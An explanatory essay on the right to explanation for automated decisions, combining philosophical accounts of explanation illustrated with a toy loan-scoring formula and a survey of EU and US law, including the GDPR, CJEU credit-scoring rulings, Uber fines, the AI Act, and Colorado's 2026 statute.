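# Should AI Systems Have to Explain Their Decisions as People Do?

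## What it means to explain a decision

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, wholly or largely on its own. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to rate teachers or advise on parole. When a human official turns somebody down, that person can usually ask why and expect reasons, even if they are poor ones. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the deployer (the bank, employer or agency that uses the system) owes the affected person (the one the decision is about) the kind of account a human official would give. Several laws already grant affected people a right to explanation, an enforceable claim to learn how or why an automated decision came out as it did.

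People disagree partly because the word "explain" covers several different requests. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that if any answer to a why-question counts as an explanation, then so does saying that an opaque algorithm produced the decision, which is inadequate for most purposes. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare this answer to a parent's "because I said so", which is a reason of a sort but teaches the child only that the parent is in charge.

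A small invented case makes the requests easier to tell apart. A bank scores each loan application with this formula:

score = 2 × (yearly income ÷ €10,000) + years of credit history − 3 × missed payments

A bank lends to anyone who scores at least 10 points. One applicant gets 6 points for earning €30,000 a year and 4 for having four years of credit history, but loses 3 for one missed payment. The total is 7, so the bank refuses the loan.

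### What would have changed the answer

The most direct way to explain the refusal is to look for a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. In Taylor's example, a thrown rock explains a broken window, at least in part, if the window would have stayed whole had nobody thrown it. The same test works on the loan. Without the missed payment, the applicant would score 6 + 4 = 10 and get the money. Three more years of credit history would also bring the score to 10 (6 + 7 − 3), as would €15,000 more income (9 + 4 − 3).

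All three statements are true, and nothing in the arithmetic makes one of them the real explanation. Mixed changes, such as one more year plus €10,000 more income, also work, so the full list is longer. The test can also give odd results. Suppose a second applicant has the same income and history but two missed payments, and scores 4. Removing either missed payment raises the score to 7, which is still a refusal, so neither is a difference maker on its own, though the two together are.

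A causal explanation explains an event by what brought it about, and a popular way to give one is to cite difference makers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes an influential version by the philosopher James Woodward, in which a causal explanation answers a range of questions about what would have happened had things been different and leaves out whatever would not have altered the result. Such an explanation would include the applicant's income but not their shoe size.

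Other causal explanations trace a mechanism step by step: the program reads three numbers, multiplies, adds, subtracts, compares 7 with 10 and prints a refusal. One can have the difference makers without the mechanism. A drug trial can establish that a drug cures people while everyone remains ignorant of how, and an outsider could likewise learn which inputs swing a lending model without any idea of what goes on inside it. (Whether "causal" is strictly the right word for the step from inputs to score is debatable, since that step is arithmetic. Taylor stays neutral on this, and notes that philosophers have extended difference making to non-causal explanation too.)

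### The general rule

A law-based explanation shows an event to be an instance of a general regularity. The classic account is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out in detail. In this model an explanation is a valid argument from true premises. At least one premise must be a law that the argument cannot do without, and the conclusion is the event that needs explaining. For the loan:

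- The bank refuses every applicant who scores under 10.
- This applicant scored 7.
- So the bank refused this applicant.

For Hempel, an explanation helps us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected. The applicant also learns that everyone below the cutoff gets the same answer, which no list of the factors that made a difference would include.

It is unclear whether a bank's lending rule counts as a law. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the claim that all members of a certain school board in 1964 are bald. The claim about the board may be true, but only by accident, so it doesn't explain why any member is bald. The bank's rule isn't accidental in this way, because it would have covered any other applicant, but the bank could change it at any time. On Woodward's account, a generalisation can explain without holding everywhere.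 Hooke's law, for example, explains how springs behave even though it fails when a spring is stretched too far.

A harder problem is that a law can be true and cover a case without explaining it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, if a bank refuses every applicant who scores under 10, then it refuses every left-handed applicant who scores under 10. A left-handed applicant's refusal follows from that narrower rule, but being left-handed has no bearing on the decision.

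Whether a derivation explains something also depends on its direction. One can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, one can work back from the score of 7, the income and the credit history to the one missed payment, but this does not explain why the applicant missed it. A common diagnosis, which Salmon shares, is that these derivations leave out the causes.

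### The bank's reasons

The applicant could know both the difference makers and the rule without knowing why the bank counts missed payments. To learn that, the applicant needs a reason explanation, which explains an action by what the agent believed, wanted or took to justify it. Not every cause of an action is a reason in this sense. In an example from *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021), illness explains why Aruna failed to collect a friend from the airport, but it was not a consideration Aruna acted on.

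People at the bank chose the scoring program's formula, so their reasons can help explain its decisions. This is true even if reason explanations suit only people, as some critics conclude because it is hard to attribute beliefs and wants to a program. Suppose the bank's credit committee believed that customers who have missed one payment are more likely to stop repaying altogether, and wanted fewer such customers. That belief and that want explain the −3, which in turn explains the refusal.

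Taylor's mortgage example shows why someone might want this in addition to a difference maker. A lender turns an applicant down and cites the lack of a long-term loan history. The lender may count loan history because it is a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it goes along with affluence, which Taylor considers arguably less fair and more likely to entrench inequality. The toy formula has the same ambiguity. It awards one point per year of credit history and gives the applicant a 7 whichever motive the committee had, so the motive can't be determined from the formula.

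### Whether the bank should

Justification is what makes a decision right or acceptable, whether or not it caused the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a tax on sugary drinks. A finance minister might introduce the tax because it will reduce child obesity, which is both a good reason for the tax and the minister's own reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity would still be an equally good reason for the tax, but it would not be the minister's reason for introducing it.

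A reason can also explain a decision without justifying it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, and this explains the killing even though she is innocent and nothing justifies it. Similarly, if the credit committee's belief about missed payments is false, the belief still explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. If the committee chose the rule on a hunch and later data support it, the data provide a justification that played no part in the decision. Even if the rule is accurate, people can still disagree about, for example, whether one missed payment should cancel three years of credit history, or whether a payment missed during a hospital stay should count at all.

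People easily move from learning what a rule is to judging it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that people usually rely on intuition to do this, without acknowledging it, and judge the rule by whether it seems sensible. Selbst and Barocas find this unsatisfying for machine learning, which is often valued because it uncovers statistical relationships that defy intuition.

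Which of these explanations is right depends on who is asking and why. Besold and Uckelman list five answers to the question of why a certain car is red, including that it reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, that somebody painted it, and that the dealer had no other colour in stock. A physics class wants the wavelengths, while a friend of an owner who usually dislikes red wants to hear about the dealer. They think an explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question and help the hearer act in a more informed way, but need only approximate the truth. Not everyone in this dispute would accept that last point. For the refused applicant, the missed payment is the simplest difference maker but the least useful for a second attempt, because it is in the past. The applicant can at least aim for the €15,000. Neither fact will much help a campaigner who thinks the bank treats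 poor customers badly and wants to hear about reasons and justification.

### One refusal and the whole system

An explanation can also be about the system, meaning how it treats applicants in general. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes the questions that different people ask. A system's builders want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. The subject of a decision is more likely to ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli links explanations of particular decisions to challenges and appeals, where the subject needs to know how the system reached that one result.

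The whole toy model fits on one line, and anyone who has that line and the passing score can work out every decision the bank will make. But the reason for one decision isn't enough to work out the whole system. This applicant was rejected because of a missed payment, yet someone with €50,000 of income, six years of history and one missed payment scores 10 + 6 − 3 = 13 and gets the loan.

An explanation of one refusal also does not reveal a double standard. Suppose the bank required 12 points from applicants in one district and 10 from everybody else. An applicant from that district with 11 points could be told, truthfully, that one more year of credit history would have been enough, and never learn that applicants elsewhere needed fewer points. Taylor argues more generally that to judge fairness, people need information about how evenly the deployer applies its criteria across a population,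 as well as about the individual case.

### Why people cannot follow a decision

In this debate, opacity means that people cannot find out what a system's decisions are based on. It has several causes, which need different remedies.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. If the bank keeps its formula secret, the applicant can't see how it works, even though it would take only a minute to understand. Publishing the formula would fix this. A second source is lack of training. If the bank publishes the formula as four pages of program code, a programmer can read it but the applicant can't, so the applicant needs a plain-language version or a competent adviser. The third source, complexity, is the hardest to fix. The bank could publish everything and still nobody, including its own engineers, could trace how the application led to a refusal. Taylor calls this algorithmic opacity and attributes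 it to the way a system's decision-making emerges from the interaction of code with complex training data.

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow because it is secret, too complex, or both. Vredenburgh gives the example of IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate schoolteachers, and whose results it used to help decide whom to fire. The model was both complicated and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to explain why. Vredenburgh adds that a bureaucracy can be opaque in much the same way.

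A rule can also be easy to read but hard to make sense of. If the bank's formula took off two points for applications sent after midnight, anyone could read that rule, but most people would still want to know why it was there. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* separates models that are inscrutable from models that are nonintuitive, and argues that the usual calls for explanation conflate the two. An inscrutable model needs a sensible description of its rules, whereas people may already have that description for a nonintuitive model and still not know why the rules are what they are. *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, likewise finds four separate complaints behind the demand for explainable algorithms. It suggests that all four can be addressed in the long run, and that they may amount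 to commonsense principles for any system, algorithmic or not.

### Models whose weights nobody wrote

A person chose the 2, the 1 and the −3 in the toy model, but in machine learning a program works out such numbers from data. The developers collect records of past loans, with details such as each borrower's income and history, and whether the borrower repaid. They choose a general form of formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and give the weights arbitrary starting values. In the most common method, a training program then compares the formula's output with what happened and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, until further shifts bring little improvement. A trained model is the formula together with the final weights.

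A trained model can still be easy to read. The bank could train its three-weight formula this way, and the result would be as short as before, with perhaps −2.7 in place of −3. But training changes the reason explanation. If the applicant asks why a missed payment lowers the score by 2.7 points, the committee can only reply that this number fitted the old records best. People still chose the records, the inputs, the definition of a good loan and the passing score. Selbst and Barocas would have the applicant look at those choices, because to know why the rules are what they are, one has to examine how the developers built the model as well as the model itself.

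A trained model's size and structure make it hard to understand by reading it. A neural network, a common type of trained model, passes its inputs through layers of small calculations. Each layer feeds the next, and every connection has a weight. A modest network has thousands of weights and the largest have many billions, though a lender's scoring model may be far smaller than the largest networks.

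The weights also no longer mean anything individually. In the toy formula, a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by three points. In a network, its effect can depend on income, length of history and combinations of inputs that nobody has a name for, so the same missed payment can ruin one application and barely affect another. Someone who printed out every weight would have a complete and accurate description of the system, but most likely still wouldn't know why the bank refused the loan.

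### The positions in dispute

Some critics hold that reasons explain what people do, but that a machine's output should be explained by causes and general laws. Others object to making explanation an enforceable right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Defenders of the right, including Vredenburgh, answer that people need explanations to contest mistaken or unfair decisions and to plan their lives under rules they cannot escape. Taylor thinks society should stop making explanation its central demand and judge automated decisions mainly by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

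## What explanation laws require today

Several laws already require deployers to explain automated decisions, but the required explanations differ. Depending on where the refused loan applicant lives, the bank may have to say what would have changed the result or list the factors that counted most. In Colorado, from January 2027, most deployers will have to describe little more than the software's role and the kinds of data it used. The European Union has gone furthest, mainly through its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

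### The GDPR's wording

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the deployer must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention explanation.

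Articles 13 to 15 come closer to requiring an explanation. Articles 13 and 14 cover what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 covers what it must tell them when they ask. People must get "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. Most of the argument has been about that quoted phrase, which Douglas (2025) cites in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*.

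In the GDPR, a right to an explanation of the individual decision appears only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and set out its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

### Whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the dispute in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They predicted that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people could tell which inputs matter most, or whether belonging to a minority makes an applicant less likely to get a loan.

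Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a single decision, and argued that the GDPR required only the first. They based part of their argument on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation among the safeguards in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital, which looks deliberate.

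Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's other main argument concerned timing. An organisation has to give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so those notices can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and the "envisaged" consequences it mentions are also future ones. They concluded that Article 15 also entitles people only to general information, even when they ask after the decision.

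Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that the information has to be meaningful to the affected person, who probably has no technical training. It should at least let that person use their other rights. For example, someone who doesn't know how a system reached a decision can do little with a right to contest it. Selbst and Powles also doubted that general and individual explanations are so distinct. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a full description of the system plus the person's data is enough to work out the decision, as with the toy bank's formula.

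Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had a good case about Article 22, based on the text alone. Their reading of Article 15 was weaker, because under it people who asked about a past decision would get the same information they should have had before the decision. The EU's highest court later took a view much closer to Selbst and Powles's.

### SCHUFA and who has to answer

The first of two important judgments, on 7 December 2023, was about who makes the decision. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ, after a poor report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method, but called the individual inputs and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

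This argument could have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA claimed not to have made a decision. In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The duties in Article 15 then apply to the agency too. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person objects.

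How strongly a lender has to rely on a score is still unsettled. The answer is easy for the toy bank, which refuses anyone who scores under 10, but harder if a loan officer considers the score alongside other papers and sometimes overrules it.

### What the affected person must learn

The second judgment, case C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, dealt with what an explanation must contain. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to the consumer law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

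An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. The court enforcing that finding did not know what to order, so it asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. One appropriate way to do this is to state how much different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be a concise or intelligible explanation.

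If the toy bank operated in Vienna, it could probably meet the legal requirement with a letter telling the applicant that it looked at income, credit history and missed payments, that the missed payment took three points off the score, and that without it the applicant would have got the loan. This gives the rule in outline and one difference maker. Sending the formula instead would probably not be enough, even though it fits on one line. The bank would not have to explain why its credit committee penalises missed payments, or justify doing so.

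The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation invented after the decision. The Court did not say how a deployer should meet this standard when even the model's own engineers cannot follow how it works.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, wanted to protect its method. Austrian law generally excluded access that would reveal a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see.

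This compromise will still protect some secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had gone further two years earlier, in April 2023, when it held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining Uber's automated dismissal of two drivers, from Portugal and the United Kingdom. The campaign group Worker Info Exchange had brought the case. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also reports that Uber did not comply. That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

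Regulators are still working out the details. In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on a draft about the right to explanation, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The draft covers the difference between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit either. Days earlier, the authority had published a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a human to step in.

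### The Uber fine

The same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. Suspended drivers could not earn money through Uber. If their reviews stayed low, the system closed their accounts permanently.

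The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, CNIL, through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the Article 22 finding to the complete absence of human intervention. It also lists two earlier Dutch fines: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending data outside the EU. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the new fine.

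The authority fined Uber for letting software alone make decisions where the GDPR forbids this, and for telling drivers less about automated decisions than Article 13 requires. Neither violation depends on Uber giving a particular driver a bad explanation when asked for one. Uber could have complied with Article 22 by putting a person with real authority in charge of deactivations, even if that person explained them poorly.

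### Two newer European rights

A decision also falls outside Article 22 if a person is in charge of it, and the duty to describe its logic then usually doesn't apply either. Two later EU laws partly close this gap.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", as Douglas quotes it. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of the system's output, even if a human takes the final step. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts CVs among the high-risk uses.

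Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements". Explaining the system's role means describing the process, for example that the software gave a score of 7 and a loan officer followed it. "Main elements" is ambiguous. It could mean the factors that weighed most, or it could include the officer's own reasons, which would bring Article 86 closer than anything in the GDPR to requiring an explanation of reasons. The article gives no separate right to contest the decision, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

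The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as credit scoring and hiring until December 2027 at the latest. EU lawmakers have since passed an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. The chapter that the Commission proposed to delay contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but not Article 86, so people could dispute whether anyone can use the right before those rules apply.

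The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is narrower and clearer. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and its rules apply through national laws from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The borrower can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if the automated processing did not determine the outcome alone. This is probably the most useful of the European rights for someone refused a car loan, because it combines an explanation with a review by a person.

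### Pending changes to Article 22

The GDPR may change soon. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to cut businesses' cost of complying with EU digital laws. According to PPC Land, the package would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also settle an old argument about the contract exception by letting a deployer call an automated decision necessary even if a human could have made it.

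The duty to give meaningful information is in Articles 13 to 15, so this matters less for explanation than it may seem. A separate part of the proposal could matter more, because it would let organisations refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A dismissed driver who wants evidence for an employment claim might then have to defend their motive before getting any explanation.

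None of this was law by late October 2026. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed on their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that talks with the Parliament come next (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the two sides agree on a text, the original Article 22 stands.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

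The United States has no general right to explanation, but since the 1970s, long before lenders used machine learning, it has required them to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender must either give the reasons or tell applicants they have a right to ask for them. Applicants can sue for damages if it does neither.

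Regulation B requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant scored too low or fell short of its internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

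So the "reasons" in American credit law are inputs that lowered the score, not reason explanations. The commentary allows several ways of choosing them. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and to report the biggest shortfalls. Suppose that at the toy bank those people average 6 points for income, 5 for credit history and −1 for missed payments, for a total of 10. The refused applicant has 6, 4 and −3. The shortfalls are 0, 1 and 2, so the notice would list missed payments first and credit history second. It would leave out income, although the applicant would have got the loan with another €15,000 of income.

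The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the closest reason on the government's sample form if it is not the real one. For example, "purchasing history" is probably too vague if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what they bought or where they bought it.

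The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars only interpreted the law, and the Act and Regulation B remain in force. A lender that uses a black-box model still has to give specific reasons, and a low score from the model doesn't count as one. But the bureau no longer has a published position that a lender that can't give specific reasons must stop using the model, which leaves more for the courts to decide.

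### Colorado's retreat from reasons

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have made organizations using AI state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

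The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services, with large exemptions for insurers and health providers already subject to other rules. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people, even if the system does not decide alone.

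After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell people how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the system used. These details describe the system, so an applicant could learn that the bank used LoanScore 4.2 and data from a credit bureau and still not know that one missed payment caused the denial.

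The affected person can also correct wrong data, though not scores, predictions or opinions, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. Somebody must therefore be able to identify those factors, but the bill doesn't clearly require the deployer to tell the affected person what they are. The attorney general must adopt rules on what the notices contain by 1 January 2027, and these may fill some of the gap.

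Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and in most cases must first give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation, a requirement that expires in 2030. Affected people get no new right to sue. Deployers can withhold trade secrets as long as they tell the person they are doing so, and there is no equivalent of the EU procedure in which an authority or court examines the secret and weighs it. The law covers much of the state's economy, but the legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, enough for an estimated 0.4 of a full-time post.

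The bill would probably not have helped the Uber drivers either. It excludes fraud-prevention technology, and its employment provisions cover only jobs that create or may create an employer-employee relationship, which Uber has generally denied having with its drivers.

### The five laws compared

| Law | Trigger | What the person learns | Kind of explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Which data the deployer used and how, in terms the person can follow | The rule in outline, often with difference makers | Usually human intervention and a right to contest; complaint to a regulator; court action |
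| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Description of the process; possibly the human's reasons | Complaint to the national authority for AI |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, and the logic and risks of the processing | The rule in outline | Human review of the assessment and the decision |
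| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusal of credit, or other adverse action on it, by any method | Specific, principal reasons | The factors that counted most | Lawsuit for damages |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced | The system's role and, on request, its name and kinds of data | Description of the system | Data correction; human review where commercially reasonable; attorney general only |

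With the possible exception of Article 86, none of these laws entitles the applicant to learn why the people at the bank chose their rule, and none makes the bank justify the rule as part of the explanation. The applicant can later question whether the rule is justified, by contesting the decision or asking a human to review it, but must build the argument from the factors or system details the bank has disclosed. Discrimination law sometimes forces a deployer to defend a rule in court, but this requires a separate claim, which usually depends on how the rule affects a group.

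## The case that human-style explanation is the wrong test for machines

The refused applicant can rarely demand reasons of the kind a loan officer would give. One line of argument implies that this is no loss when a model makes the decision, because a model has no reasons to give. It goes roughly like this:

1. People explain one another's actions by reasons. This works because they share a psychology and a practice of holding each other to account.
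2. A reason explanation is true only if whoever acted had that reason and acted on it.
3. A scoring model believes nothing and wants nothing, so it has no reasons.
4. A reason explanation of a model's output is therefore false, or at best a figure of speech.
5. People explain other things that lack reasons, such as storms and engines, by causes and general laws, and they should explain models the same way.

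This case is a reconstruction from several writers, none of whom seems to hold all of it. Taylor defends the claims about reasons, but recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes and never asks for law-based explanations. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply law-based explanation to neural networks, but they want to show that people can already explain networks, not to oppose explanation rights. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, come closest to stating the causal half of the case outright. They want researchers to use methods from the life sciences to find out how a trained network works as a whole.

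### How people explain one another

In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) compare two remarks about a student called Anne: she studied all night because she wanted to do well, and she was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well. Both explanations use the same words, but only the first gives Anne's reason. She chose to study in order to do well, whereas the wish just made her nervous, and she may not have noticed the connection.

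According to these psychologists, people who give a reason explanation assume two things about the person who acted. First, the person was aware of the reason. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room if she didn't know that he had. Second, the action follows from the person's beliefs and wants by ordinary practical logic. Someone who wants to get fitter, and believes that running will make them fitter, goes running. The toy bank's credit committee also fits this pattern, since it has a belief about missed payments and wants fewer defaults.

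People sometimes explain a deliberate act by the background to someone's reasons rather than the reasons themselves, as when they say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy. When they think behaviour is unintentional, they cite only causes, much as they would for any physical event.

The shared psychology matters because giving someone else's reason means taking that person's point of view, which is easier when the two minds work alike. People have a motive to do this because they hold each other to account. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew on more than 250 social science publications, Miller (2018) notes that the law and the rules of sport punish deliberate violations more harshly than accidental ones. Anyone who wants to blame or excuse somebody therefore needs to know what that person was trying to do.

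Miller also warns that beliefs and wants may not be what causes human behaviour. Miller says this everyday psychology describes "how we think we think". The shared psychology explains why people give and understand reasons so readily, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons are true. Judging whether people explain themselves accurately requires separate evidence.

### Why a scoring model has no reasons

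A scoring model meets neither of Malle's conditions. The toy formula subtracts three points for a missed payment without being aware of the payment, and it has no wish to avoid bad loans for the subtraction to serve. A network of 10,000 weights does more arithmetic, but it doesn't obviously have such a wish either.

Another sign of a goal is trying different means when one fails, which the psychologist Fritz Heider treated as the mark of intentional action. In an example Miller repeats, Romeo would climb or knock down a wall to reach Juliet, while iron filings that meet a wall on the way to a magnet stop there. A credit model is like the filings, because it doesn't look for another way to refuse the loan if someone deletes the missed payment from the record.

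*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues the point more generally, against Zerilli and others who think that existing methods can show a model's reasons. It considers two views of what a reason explanation is. On the first, reasons are states that cause or dispose an agent to act. A black-box model has internal states, but it is unclear how any of them could amount to the attitude that a missed payment *counts against* lending. On the second, a reason explanation presents a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's perspective, so whoever gives one should be able to answer questions about what ought to count. An applicant could ask a loan officer why a payment missed during a hospital stay should matter, but a credit model has no perspective from which to answer.

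For credit models I find nothing in this to dispute.

 Language models, which write out something that looks like deliberation, are a harder case.

### Taylor's path from explanation to outcomes

Taylor starts with the purposes of explanations. The first is transparency, which matters mostly because it serves other ends. It lets people judge whether a decision was fair and whether a system harms society, and it protects their autonomy, meaning roughly their control over their own affairs.

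In 2020, during the pandemic, automated calculations replaced exams for many pupils in the United Kingdom. The calculations took each school's expected performance into account, so pupils at underperforming schools got lower grades, which caused a public outcry over fairness. An example involving autonomy is someone whose health insurer turns them down for an existing condition. They can't change the condition, but they can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

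An explanation that serves these ends has to name factors that made a difference to the decision, and choose the ones that suit the purpose of the person asking. "You have no loan history" is more useful to a refused applicant than "The system avoids credit risk and your application looked risky," which is true of almost every refusal and gives the applicant nothing to act on.

Sometimes people need more than a well-chosen difference maker to judge a system. Taylor imagines a viewer who asks why YouTube has lined up a conspiracy video. The system may have chosen it because it resembles others the viewer has watched, and similar videos keep people watching, which sounds fairly harmless. Or the system may favour similar videos for this viewer because people who watch conspiracy videos are more likely than others to binge. Similarity is the difference maker in both versions, but the second is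 more exploitative. The mortgage lender whose motive for counting loan history is unclear presents the same problem. In both cases, Taylor thinks, people also need to know why the factor made a difference.

Taylor then asks whether all this adds up to a right. Showing that explanations would be good to have doesn't establish a right to them, because their value must also justify the burden of providing them. Taylor sees three obstacles:

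- Difference makers may not be reliably available from complex systems. Taylor calls this an open empirical question, but adds that an explanation available only in principle would not help, because actual people need to use it.
- Reasons may not exist at all. Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car, or asking a cloud to explain why it rained.
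- Even if companies could supply such explanations, doing so would expose them to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Taylor doesn't treat this as fatal, but it means that the case for a right has to be very strong.

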